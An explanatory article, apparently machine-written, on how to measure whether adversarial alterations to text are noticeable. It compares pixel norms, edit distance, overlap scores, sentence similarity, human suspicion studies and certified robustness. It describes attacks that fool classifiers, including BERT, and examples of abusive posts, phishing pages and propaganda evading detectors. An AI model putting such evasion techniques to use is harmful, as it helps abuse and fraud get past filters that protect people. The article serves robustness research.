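# Measuring how noticeable adversarial text is: edit distances, similarity filters and human judgement

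## Adversarial text and why pixel distances do not carry over to it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still take it for the same thing. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described such inputs in 2013, for image classifiers. In adversarial text, someone alters a review, an email or a question so that a language model errs, while human readers should still see it as the same text. Spammers can use it to get past filters, and researchers use it to test how brittle a model is. In both cases, someone has to decide how much the text can change and still count as the same.

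*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) opens with a ten-word film review: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." The target was a version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, fine-tuned to classify Rotten Tomatoes reviews as positive or negative. BERT correctly rated the sentence negative, but rated it positive when "film" was changed to "films". No reader would think the change made the review positive. The swapped word is the perturbation, and the search procedure that found it is an attack.

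### How image researchers measure a small change

An image is already a list of numbers. A grey pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour pixel has three such values. Subtracting the original image from the altered one leaves a list of differences, *v*, and an L<sub>p</sub> norm condenses that list into a single size:

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

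Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three versions in wide use. L<sub>0</sub>, which needs its own definition, counts the pixels that changed. L<sub>2</sub> is straight-line distance. L<sub>∞</sub> is the largest change to any single value, max |*v*<sub>i</sub>|, so an attack under an L<sub>∞</sub> limit can change every pixel, as long as it changes no value by more than the limit.

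Take a patch of four grey pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 121 | 119 | 200 |
| Altered | 128 | 113 | 119 | 205 |
| Difference | +8 | −8 | 0 | +5 |

Here L<sub>0</sub> is 3, L<sub>2</sub> is √(64 + 64 + 0 + 25) ≈ 12.4, and L<sub>∞</sub> is 8. Researchers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, which makes L<sub>∞</sub> 8/255, or about 0.031. This is also the most familiar limit in the field. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant image classifiers, uses it for the CIFAR collections of tiny photographs and uses 4/255 for the larger pictures of ImageNet. The patch just meets the 8/255 limit, but it would fail if pixel 4 had gone from 200 to 209.

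The limit still permits an attack to make many different changes. Each pixel in the patch can take 17 values (eight steps up, eight down, or no change), so four pixels have 17<sup>4</sup> = 83,521 permitted versions. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and its number of permitted versions has nearly 3,800 digits. An attack can search these versions efficiently because the model's error changes smoothly with brightness, so calculus shows whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

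### What the pixel bound gets right and wrong

The bound does two jobs at once. It should keep the correct label the same, and it should keep the change hard to see.

Pixel distance works fairly well for limiting attacks to changes that preserve an image's true label. Croce and colleagues adopted limits that earlier researchers had chosen so that the true label should survive any permitted change. In a 2018 lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Ian Goodfellow showed why L<sub>∞</sub> became the usual choice. With handwritten digits, the other norms can put a digit of a different class closer to the original than a noisy copy of the same digit. There are exceptions, since *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that small adversarial changes sway people's perception too.

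The bound is less reliable as a measure of visibility. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people fifty bird photographs each, some clean and some altered, and asked which were altered. People almost always missed the smallest changes, of 1/255, but caught over 80% of the altered images at 8/255. These viewers had seen samples and knew what to look for, so a casual viewer would presumably catch fewer, but "imperceptible" is still too strong a word for the standard limit.

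Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any L<sub>p</sub> norm could match human eyesight. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change until the picture looked just noticeably different. If a change shifts *s* values by the same amount *a*, its norm is *a* · *s*<sup>1/p</sup>. So if an L<sub>p</sub> norm matched eyesight, two changes with equal *s* should become visible at equal *a*, whatever the value of *p*. On a photograph of a cat, people noticed 288 altered values scattered at random once the shift reached a median of 62 levels. When the 288 values lay around the cat's eyes, 37 levels were enough, a difference that no choice of *p* can explain.

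Pixel distance does not always match how noticeable a change is. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that the same shift in pixel values is easier to see on a flat area, such as clear sky, than on a textured one. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that hardly anyone notices a slight rotation of a picture, even though it changes nearly every pixel and so produces a large distance.

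Some researchers therefore add a learned distance such as LPIPS, which compares how an image network responds to the two pictures. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found a correlation of 0.94 between one version of LPIPS and what human viewers noticed, though Sen and colleagues had found that distances taken from a deep network did not match their viewers' judgements either. Recent papers word their claims more carefully. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) still works at 8/255, but it reports that its altered images are about as far from the originals on LPIPS as images cropped by two pixels, and it makes "no claim of invisibility".

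The pixel bound is therefore rough, but it is easy to compute, gives everyone the same result, and usually keeps an image's true label unchanged. No measure for text has all three properties.

### Why the bound fails for text

There are seven grey levels between 120 and 128, but there is nothing between "film" and "films". The smallest possible edit to a text is one whole character, and Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that readers can generally perceive even that. Morris and colleagues conclude from this that two different strings are never entirely indistinguishable. Look-alike letters from other alphabets come close to being an exception. Adversarial text therefore can't be defined by edits that are too small to see, although someone who sees only the version with "films" has nothing to compare it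 with and may not notice the edit.

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its position in a fixed vocabulary list. A limit on how far these numbers can change would not keep the text similar. If "film" is entry 5,000, a limit of eight would allow any entry from 4,992 to 5,008, which might include "river" and "seven". The positions are arbitrary labels, and shuffling the list would change the distances between them without changing the sentence.

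Only L<sub>0</sub> also applies to text, because it does not require the values it compares to have an order. It counts the positions at which two sentences differ. Dividing this count by the number of words in the sentence gives the perturbation rate, which *PivotAttack* (2026), an attack on text classifiers, uses as one of its limits. The film review has one changed word out of ten, so its rate is 1/10. The rate would be the same if the attack had replaced "film" with "soup", because it does not depend on which word is substituted.

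Inside the model, each token number leads to a vector, a long list of numbers that the model learned in training. Vectors can vary continuously, so a small ball around the vector for "film" makes sense geometrically, but it usually contains no other word's vector. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, using Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. They nudged the word vectors of whole texts in the direction that most increased the model's error, within an L<sub>2</sub> limit of 0.1, and then looked up the vocabulary entry nearest to each nudged vector. Across six tasks, the nearest entry was always the original token.

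In a robustness test, such nudges to the word vectors cut the average score of a model without the team's defences from 53 to 32. But an attacker who has only a keyboard can't make them, because no sequence of actual words produces the nudged vectors. Widening the ball until it includes a second word would give the attacker something to type, but that nearest neighbour is not guaranteed to mean the same as the original word.

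The most serious difficulty is that a small change to a text can alter the right answer, and even a perfect distance measure would not remove it. Michel and colleagues give the pair "he's very friendly" and "he's very adversarial", which differ by one word and have opposite meanings. Changing "Skip" to "See" in the film review turns it into a recommendation. Character edits can also change the meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested attacks on image generators that could edit at most two characters of a prompt, and the attacks turned "bear" into "beer" and "stop" into "shop". The generator then drew what the new prompt described, so counting these cases as successful attacks would have penalised it for following the prompt correctly. A pixel limit of 8/255 mostly rules out such cases in images, but in text even a limit of one word, the tightest that allows any change, does not.

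### A goal and a list of constraints

In place of the norm, Morris and colleagues put a definition with two parts. Let *F* be the model, *x* the original text and *x*<sub>adv</sub> the altered one. A goal function *G* records whether the attack got what it wanted from the model. Constraints *C*<sub>1</sub> to *C*<sub>n</sub> are tests that compare the altered text with the original, and each returns pass or fail. The altered text counts as adversarial only if

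$$G(F, x_{adv}) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C_i(x, x_{adv}) = 1 \ \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The image case also fits this form, with the single constraint that the L<sub>∞</sub> distance be at most 8/255. Text has more constraints, which Morris and colleagues sort into four families: meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, and absence of suspicion.

The attack on the film review was untargeted, meaning that any wrong label would do. A targeted attack must produce one particular label, and an attack on a translation system may aim to plant a chosen word in the output. The constraints in the film review example required the new word to be close to the old one, the new sentence to be close to the old sentence, and a grammar checker to find no new errors. The replacement word "films" met all three constraints, but the altered sentence dismisses several films, while the soundtrack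 presumably belongs to only one. Whether that is a change of meaning depends on how strictly one reads, and under the formula, whoever writes the constraints decides how strict to be.

Recent attacks follow this pattern. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) replaces words one at a time until a stand-in model changes its label or similarity to the original drops to a set threshold. Without the threshold, according to the paper, the text may drift far from the original meaning. *PivotAttack* draws replacements from the nearest words in a vector space, picks the candidate sentence most similar to the original, and caps the perturbation rate. *Robustness in Both Domains* forbids edits that create a new dictionary word, a constraint added after "bear" became "beer". With this rule, the altered prompts mostly kept their meaning, apart from a few words, such as "grads", that were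 missing from the dictionary.

Pass-or-fail tests suit classifiers, where a label either flips or doesn't. Translation quality falls by degrees, so Michel and colleagues proposed a graded version for translation. The score *s*<sub>src</sub> measures how similar the altered input is to the original, from 0 to 1, and *d*<sub>tgt</sub> is the fraction by which the translation's quality fell. An attack succeeds if the two add up to more than 1, which means it destroyed more meaning in the output than in the input. An attack with an input similarity of 0.9 that lowers the translation's score by 25% reaches 1.15 and succeeds. One with a similarity of 0.6 that lowers the score by 30% reaches 0.9 and fails, even though it damaged the translation more.

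### Characters, words and paraphrases

Suitable constraints depend on what an attack changes. Character-level attacks misspell words, as in "Skip the flim", and rely on readers to recognize the intended word. Michel and colleagues swapped letters inside a word, turning the French "Pourquoi" into "Puorquoi", and required that the result not be in the model's vocabulary. If no swap met this requirement, they repeated the last letter. The word-based translation models of that time represented all unknown words by the same symbol, so a typo that barely slows a reader could prevent the model from identifying the word. A grammar or spelling test would reject nearly all such texts, so attackers usually limit the Levenshtein distance, the number of character edits, instead.

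Attacks on words replace, insert or delete whole words. A replacement is usually meant to be a synonym, as when "Skip the film" becomes "Skip the movie", but it can also be another form of the same word, such as "films" for "film". These attacks are harder to check than misspellings because the altered text is supposed to be correct English with the same meaning as the original.

A paraphrase might rewrite the sentence as "Don't bother with the film, get the Philip Glass soundtrack instead." Researchers in 2018 used translation systems to produce such rewrites. The perturbation rate is of little use here because almost every word has changed and the two sentences no longer line up position by position. A reader would still accept the paraphrase as the same advice. Checking this automatically requires a way to compare meanings, and most studies have used vectors for that.

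### Word vectors and sentence encoders

Word vectors give each word a list of numbers, often several hundred, which a program learns from large amounts of text. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with vectors that point in similar directions. The usual way to compare two of them, *u* and *v*, is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|_2 \, \|v\|_2} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

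As a toy example, suppose the vector for "film" is (3, 4) and the vector for "movie" is (4, 3). Their dot product is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A word at (−4, 3) would be at a right angle to "film" and score 0, and one at (−3, −4) would point the opposite way and score −1. Doubling a vector's length doesn't change its scores, because they depend only on direction. However, words that appear in similar contexts don't always have similar meanings. "Good" and "bad" appear in much the same sentences, so many attacks use counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.

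A sentence encoder represents a whole sentence as a vector, just as word vectors represent single words. One simple design, used by Liu and colleagues, runs the text through a language model and averages the vectors that the last layer produces for each token. Each token's vector depends on the surrounding words, so "glass" next to "philip" gets a different vector from "glass" next to "water". The same cosine formula then compares the two sentences, even if they differ in length and share few words. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025), a study of classifiers under attack, reports a similarity of 0.992 between an altered email and its original, and 0.735 in a contrasting case. A filter with a minimum similarity between those two numbers would accept the first email and reject the second.

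## Deciding what must stay the same, and for which reader

A similarity filter is only useful once someone has decided what the altered text must preserve. A spammer, a student with a machine-written essay and a researcher testing a classifier would decide differently, mostly because different people will read the result.

### Four families of constraints

Morris and colleagues illustrate their four types of constraint with a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Each altered version below breaks one constraint.

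| Constraint | What it asks of the altered text | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | It says what the original said | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammar | It has no new grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Most of its characters match the original | Shall i conpp\$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | It looks as if nobody has modified it | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

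The last version keeps the meaning and the grammar, but "gonna" looks out of place beside "thee". The word was first recorded in 1806, nearly two centuries after Shakespeare died. How suspicious a sentence looks also depends on where it appears. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence can pass in a kindergartner's homework and still look wrong in an academic paper.

Meaning and overlap have to be judged against the original, but a reader can become suspicious without having seen it. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) therefore separates suspicion from imperceptibility, which in image research often means that people see no difference even with both versions side by side. The paper also treats suspicion as a matter of degree. For example, one of its film reviews begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". An attack on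 characters changed "graced" to "gaced", which a reader might take for a human typo. An attack on words produced "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which is much harder to explain that way.

### Validity, suspicion and detectability

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) define several properties by how readers respond to a text. Validity is the share of altered texts that readers give the original's correct label. Suspicion is the share of altered texts that readers think a computer has altered, and detectability is the share of altered words that readers can identify.

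For example, TextFooler, a 2019 attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms, turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A reader who marks only "motorbike" has found one of the three altered words, so detectability is 33%. But that one word is enough to make the whole sentence suspicious. The sentence probably fails on validity too, because "baffling" and "sappy" turn the praise into criticism.

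A text can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a program classifies passages as Modern or Early Modern English, and an attack changes "why" to its older synonym "wherefore". Morris and colleagues use this case to show that the correct label can change while the meaning stays the same. If the program then labels the passage "Early Modern", it may well be right, but an evaluator who checked only the meaning would record a successful attack.

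Altering a review often changes its meaning without changing its label. If "buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" became "buy the john williams soundtrack cd", the review would recommend a different record but would still be negative about the film. This happens in real attacks too. In a survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants gave the right label to 86.8% of the texts from one 2018 attack, close to the 88.8% for unaltered reviews, but rated how well the attack preserved meaning at only 2.09 out of 4.

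Grammar is an equally weak guide to whether a change preserves meaning or arouses suspicion. "Shall I compares thee" is ungrammatical, but its meaning is clear. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical, although hardly anyone would write it.

### Who reads the text

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what real attackers have to preserve. Their examples come mostly from images, sound and software, but Morris and colleagues built their constraint families for text on this work. It distinguishes five sets of rules, from the strictest to the loosest:

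- **Indistinguishable:** the attacker starts from a given input, and people must be unable to tell the altered version from it.
- **Content-preserving:** the attacker starts from a given input and can change it visibly, as long as the content survives. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
- **Non-suspicious:** the attacker can supply anything that looks like a real input.
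- **Content-constrained:** the attacker can supply anything that carries a certain payload, such as an advertisement.
- **Unconstrained:** the attacker can supply anything at all.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes people couldn't notice, and found no compelling case. A subtler change can help an attacker because it is easier to deny and may take longer to discover. But an attacker who can't find a subtle change can usually try an obvious one or start from a different input.

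Some readers are on the attacker's side. People who watch an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match will put up with odd cropping that helps the stream get past copyright software, as long as they can follow the fight. Morris and colleagues give the textual equivalent, an illegally shared PDF whose readers know that someone has altered it and don't care, provided that its meaning is unchanged. For such readers, preserving the meaning matters a great deal, but it hardly matters whether the text looks suspicious.

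Spam has a less willing reader, and there is often no original message to compare it with. A spammer advertising a product can use any wording that delivers the advertisement, so counting the characters that differ from an earlier message makes little sense unless the spammer has to get one particular message through the filter. The recipient is usually in a hurry, which also helps the spammer. Gilmer and colleagues point out, about images, that whether people notice a change depends on how long they have to look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

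An editor has the time and the motive to read closely. Morris and colleagues mention a plagiarised paper altered to fool a plagiarism checker, and such a paper has to stay grammatical. Machine-written essays are the current version of this case. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), a study of how to defend detectors of machine-written text, assumes an attacker who wants to change little and keep the text highly readable, so that people don't notice the attack.

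For a machine-written school essay, readability matters more than a low perturbation rate. The teacher never sees the unedited output, so they can't tell whether the student changed three words or half of them. A low perturbation rate helps preserve the essay's content, but the student may not care which argument it makes if it earns the grade. Clumsy wording is a much bigger risk because the teacher can notice it without seeing the original.

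Sometimes nobody reads the input. Altered malware only has to keep working, and an attacker trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its face-recognition system anything. A researcher testing a classifier's robustness also has no outside reader to deceive, but still has to check validity, as the "wherefore" case shows.

### Does adversarial text have to go unnoticed?

Researchers disagree about what must stay the same, partly because they use "imperceptible" in more than one sense. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) separates attacks on text that aim for visual imperceptibility, such as adding a typo so that the text still looks the same, from those that aim for semantic imperceptibility, such as swapping in a synonym so that it still means the same.

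Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that security research needs neither small changes nor polished text. In their view, researchers have mixed up four uses of adversarial text: exposing security risks, testing robustness, explaining a model's decisions and producing extra training data. Small changes matter for training data, but someone who wants to post abuse has to get past the filter and deliver the abuse, and has no reason to hide the edits. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and needing few attempts above edit distance, fluency and grammar.

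Their experiments on abusive posts support this ranking. They built a crude attack called ROCKET, based partly on tricks they had seen on social media, and compared it with older attacks. Three annotators scored whether the altered posts still carried the abuse, from 0 (none of it) to 2 (all of it). ROCKET pads posts heavily with unrelated words. It changed well over 1,000 characters per post and added about 45 grammatical errors, but its average score was 1.98. BERT-Attack, which replaces words with ones proposed by a language model, changed only 22 to 31 characters and added almost no errors, but its average score was 0.35. Ranking the two attacks by edit distance or grammar would therefore have put BERT-Attack first, even though its posts usually lost the abusive message.

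Dyrmishi and colleagues start from the premise that fake news, hate speech, spam and phishing have to work on human readers as well as get past a filter. They conclude that text is not a relevant threat if it has lost its message or if it looks computer-altered, which would make readers distrust it. In their example, an attack altered a fake news story to evade a detector. The new version mentioned a "Donald Hobo", and they argue that such invented names make the story ineffective.

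Both groups of researchers agree that an attack fails if the harmful message is lost. They disagree about text that keeps its message but looks tampered with. Whether such text still works depends on whether the reader has to believe it. An insult with a stray space in the middle of a swear word is still an insult, and the shared PDF is still worth reading, so Chen and colleagues are right about these cases. But many readers would presumably take a news story about "Donald Hobo" for a joke, and Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news get a better response when they are fluent. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the threat, and they make an exception for systems that neither involve nor affect people.

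Neither study measured belief, however. The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues used only reviews of films and services, and the annotators in the other study judged only whether the text kept its harmful meaning.

Phishing gives a more direct test. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, asked 470 people to judge screenshots of genuine and fake webpages from 15 well-known brands. Half of the participants saw fakes that were ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw fakes that had got past an automated detector. The team had made some of these evasive pages itself. Adding a row of small images at the foot of the page, making the password visible or inserting a background picture left the page about as deceptive as ordinary phishing, but adding typos made people significantly more likely to catch it.

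This result is evidence against requiring imperceptibility, because a new background changes far more of the screen than a few typos do. It also supports what Dyrmishi and colleagues say about suspicion, at least for errors in the text. Tonni and colleagues note that cybersecurity courses teach people to look for such errors in phishing emails. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so Yuan and colleagues treat the detection rates as an upper bound on those in daily life.

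The comparison with ordinary phishing pages is worth copying for phishing emails. A scam can look suspicious before anyone alters it, so an evaluator should measure how much suspicion the attack adds. Here is roughly what to measure in each situation this section covers.

| Situation | Who reads the text | What to measure | What matters less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness test of a classifier | Nobody outside the study | Validity | Suspicion |
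| Abusive post that evades a filter | The target and other users | Whether the abuse survives | Edit distance, grammar, suspicion |
| Illegally shared PDF | Someone who knows of the alteration and doesn't mind | Meaning preservation | Suspicion, detectability |
| Spam or phishing | A hurried recipient | Whether the message still works; suspicion compared with the unaltered message | Overlap with an earlier text |
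| Fake news or fake reviews | Someone who has to believe it | Validity, suspicion; detectability, to find the words that give it away | Edit distance |
| Machine-written school essay | A teacher who never sees the unedited version | Grammar, clarity, suspicion | Perturbation rate |
| Plagiarised academic paper | An editor | Grammar, meaning preservation, suspicion | Edit distance |

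## Counting edits, measuring overlap and comparing how characters look

The easiest way to compare an altered text with its original is to count the changes. Counting requires no language model or human readers, and anyone who repeats the count gets the same number.

### Levenshtein distance

The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A program finds it by comparing longer and longer beginnings of the two strings. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* characters of string *a* and the first *j* characters of string *b*. Deleting *i* characters leaves an empty string, so *D*(*i*, 0) = *i*, and likewise *D*(0, *j*) = *j*. Every other value follows from its neighbours:

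$$D(i,j) = \begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j-1) & \text{if } a_i = b_j \\ 1 + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The three options in the second line are deleting a character, inserting one and substituting one. Here is the full table for "film" and the misspelling "flim":

| | (empty) | f | l | i | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(empty)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **f** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
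| **i** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **l** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **m** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cell in row "i" and column "l" holds the distance between "fi" and "fl". The letters differ, so the program takes the smallest neighbouring value, the 0 diagonally above, and adds 1. In the last cell both letters are "m", so it copies the 2 from the diagonal. The distance is therefore 2, although the typist made only one slip. A variant called Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts a swap of adjacent letters as one edit.

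Levenshtein distance is a distance in the mathematical sense. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that it is never negative, is zero only for identical strings, and is the same in both directions. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives a normalised score between 0 and 1, which makes results for short and long texts easier to compare.

Edit distance does not measure meaning. "Now worth seeing" and "not worth seeing" are one substitution apart but give opposite advice. "Finally good enough to watch" is a fair paraphrase of "now worth seeing", but it is at least twelve edits away because it is twelve characters longer and each edit adds at most one character. Any limit from one to eleven edits would therefore accept the contradiction and reject the paraphrase.

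### Counting changed words

Papers on word-level attacks usually report the number of changed words or the perturbation rate. If an attack only replaces words, a program can count the changes by comparing the two texts position by position. If the attack inserts words, this method can overcount. For example, putting "just" in front of "skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" shifts every word by one place, so all ten positions differ. Running the Levenshtein recurrence on words instead of characters correctly counts one insertion.

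A perturbation rate is also hard to interpret without its unit and the length of the text. Changing "film" to "films" alters 10% of the words in that review but only about 2% of its characters. A 10% limit allows one changed word in a ten-word review and twenty in a 200-word review.

An attack with a very low edit rate can still change a text's argument. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023), whose BODEGA score combines the change in a classifier's output with the similarity of the two texts, describes an attack on a propaganda detector. The original sentence said that the Trump administration had been firm with Russia "despite the hysteria of the left". The attack changed "despite" to "given", one word out of 23, and the detector no longer found any propaganda. Przybyła and colleagues consider this a good adversarial example with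 a small change in meaning, but that seems generous, since the new word turns an objection into a reason.

The number of texts that a small budget permits is surprisingly large. Suppose that an attack must replace exactly three words in a 20-word sentence and has 50 candidates for each position. It can choose the positions in 1,140 ways and fill them in 50<sup>3</sup> = 125,000 ways:

$$\binom{20}{3} \times 50^3 = 1{,}140 \times 125{,}000 = 142{,}500{,}000$$

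So there are 142.5 million permitted texts, and an attacker needs only one that fools the model. Character edits also allow many versions. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports that a single text could have as many as 33,742 versions within one character edit in a collection of film-review sentences, and 85,686 in a collection of news items. An earlier study of the same two collections could also describe its limit as "one edit", but it allowed only substitutions by neighbouring keys on the keyboard, and its largest sets had 206 and 722 versions.

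### Overlap scores from machine translation

BLEU, METEOR and chrF were designed to compare a machine translation with a human one. In work on adversarial text, researchers use them to compare the altered text with the original.

BLEU counts runs of one to four words. For each length *n*, it computes the precision *p*<sub>n</sub>, the share of runs in the altered text that also occur in the original. It then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a penalty *BP* if the altered text is shorter than the original:

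$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

If "films" replaces "film" in the ten-word review, nine of the ten single words still match, as do seven of the nine pairs, five of the eight triples and four of the seven runs of four words. The product of these fractions is 1/4, and its fourth root is about 0.71. Any other new word in that position gives the same result.

METEOR aligns the words of the two sentences and scores how many match. It gives more weight to recall, the share of the original's words that have a match. It accepts different forms of a word, synonyms and some paraphrases, so "film" can match "films" or "movie". Finding these matches requires word lists and other resources for each language.

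The third score, chrF, works on runs of characters, usually one to six characters long and without spaces. It averages precision *P* and recall *R* over the six lengths and combines them. The common version, chrF2, favours recall:

$$\text{chrF2} = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

The following table compares four replacements for "film" in the same review, leaving out the full stop.

| Replacement | Changed words | Levenshtein distance | BLEU | chrF2 |
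|---|---|---|---|---|
| films | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| flim | 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| soup | 1 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| movie | 1 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The character-based scores are sensible for the plural and the typo. But "movie", the only synonym, is further from "film" in edit distance than "soup" is, and chrF2 gives both words the same score after rounding.

### How well the scores match readers' judgements

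Michel and colleagues tested the three scores against human ratings of 900 pairs of French sentences, each an original and an altered version. Three attacks produced 300 pairs each. The first could replace a word with any other in the vocabulary, and turned "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into "construisant faire cela ?" ("building do this?"). The second could choose only from the ten nearest words in the translation model's vector space. The third swapped letters inside words. Each attack changed one word in 100 pairs, two in another 100 and three in the rest.

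French speakers rated how similar the two meanings were on a six-level scale:

- **0:** the meaning is completely different, or one sentence is meaningless
- **1:** the topic is the same but the meaning differs
- **2:** some key information differs
- **3:** only details differ
- **4:** the meaning is essentially equal, but some wording is unnatural
- **5:** the meaning is essentially equal and both sentences are well formed

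Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The table gives the correlation between each score and the final ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

| Kind of change | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word in the vocabulary | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| One of the ten nearest words | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| Swapped letters | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |
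| All 900 pairs | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |

Of the metrics, chrF correlated best with the ratings, but its correlation of 0.586 means that it accounts for only about a third of their variation. It does more than track the number of changed words, since its correlation was still between 0.486 and 0.588 among pairs with the same number. Its lead may depend on the language. In the same test on English translations, chrF reached 0.497 and METEOR 0.478, a difference that was not statistically significant.

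All three scores did worst on swapped letters, possibly because the raters had no instructions for placing typos on the scale. Some might give "Puorquoi" a 5 because the meaning is intact, and others a 4 or less because the word is wrong.

Michel and colleagues also report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78 out of 100. A filter with that threshold would keep most such pairs, but it can also let through pairs whose meaning has changed. Changing "The film is now worth seeing" to "The film is not worth seeing" gives a chrF2 of 82, and the review that recommends skipping the soup scores 84.

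Which attack looks better can depend on the score. Swapping letters got the best chrF scores for preserving the input in every language the team tried, but the attack that used nearby words got better METEOR scores in Czech and German, though not in French.

### Guarantees within an edit distance

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. A robustness certificate is a stronger claim. It guarantees that a classifier *f* gives the same label to every text within distance *r* of a given text *x*, whatever method an attacker uses:

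$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le r$$

The certified radius is the largest *r* for which the proof works. At radius 1, a program can try every permitted text, but the number of texts grows exponentially with the radius, so researchers look for methods that don't require trying them all.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained small networks in which one character edit can change the gap between the scores of two labels by at most 1. If "positive" leads "negative" by 2.4, two edits can't close the gap, so the certified radius is 2. Computing the radius takes one run of the network. The table shows results for one of their three training settings. The last column gives the accuracy after a real attack with up to two edits.

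| Texts | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Certified within 1 edit | Certified within 2 edits | Accuracy after attack, up to 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 69.6% | 34.5% | 12.5% | 37.8% |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 69.7% | 18.7% | 1.8% | 26.1% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 69.6% | 28.7% | 6.8% | 52.2% |
| Fake-news detection (50 articles) | 98.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 79.3% |

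Training networks so that their answers can be certified makes them much less accurate. Similar networks trained in the ordinary way reached 86 to 89% accuracy on the film-review sentences, but none of their answers could be certified. The method doesn't yet work for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

Newer certificates do cover a transformer. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) applies randomised smoothing to RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT. The method deletes tokens from the text at random, uses the model to classify what is left, repeats this thousands of times and takes the majority vote. Two texts that differ by a few tokens often leave the same remainder, so their votes can't differ by much. The guarantee measures edit distance in tokens rather than characters, and it holds with high probability rather than certainty.

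Earlier versions of this method deleted the same share of every text. AdaptDel deletes a larger share of long texts, which can still be classified after losing more words. On spam emails, two kinds of reviews and unreliable news, this raised the average certified radius by more than 50%, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most two percentage points. The median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by a factor of up to 10^30.

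But some of those texts should get a different label. Suppose a classifier rates "now worth seeing" as positive, with a certified radius of one character. It must then rate "not worth seeing" as positive too, which is wrong. A classifier that gets both right can't have a certificate at that radius for either text, so even a perfect reader of English would have less than 100% certified accuracy.

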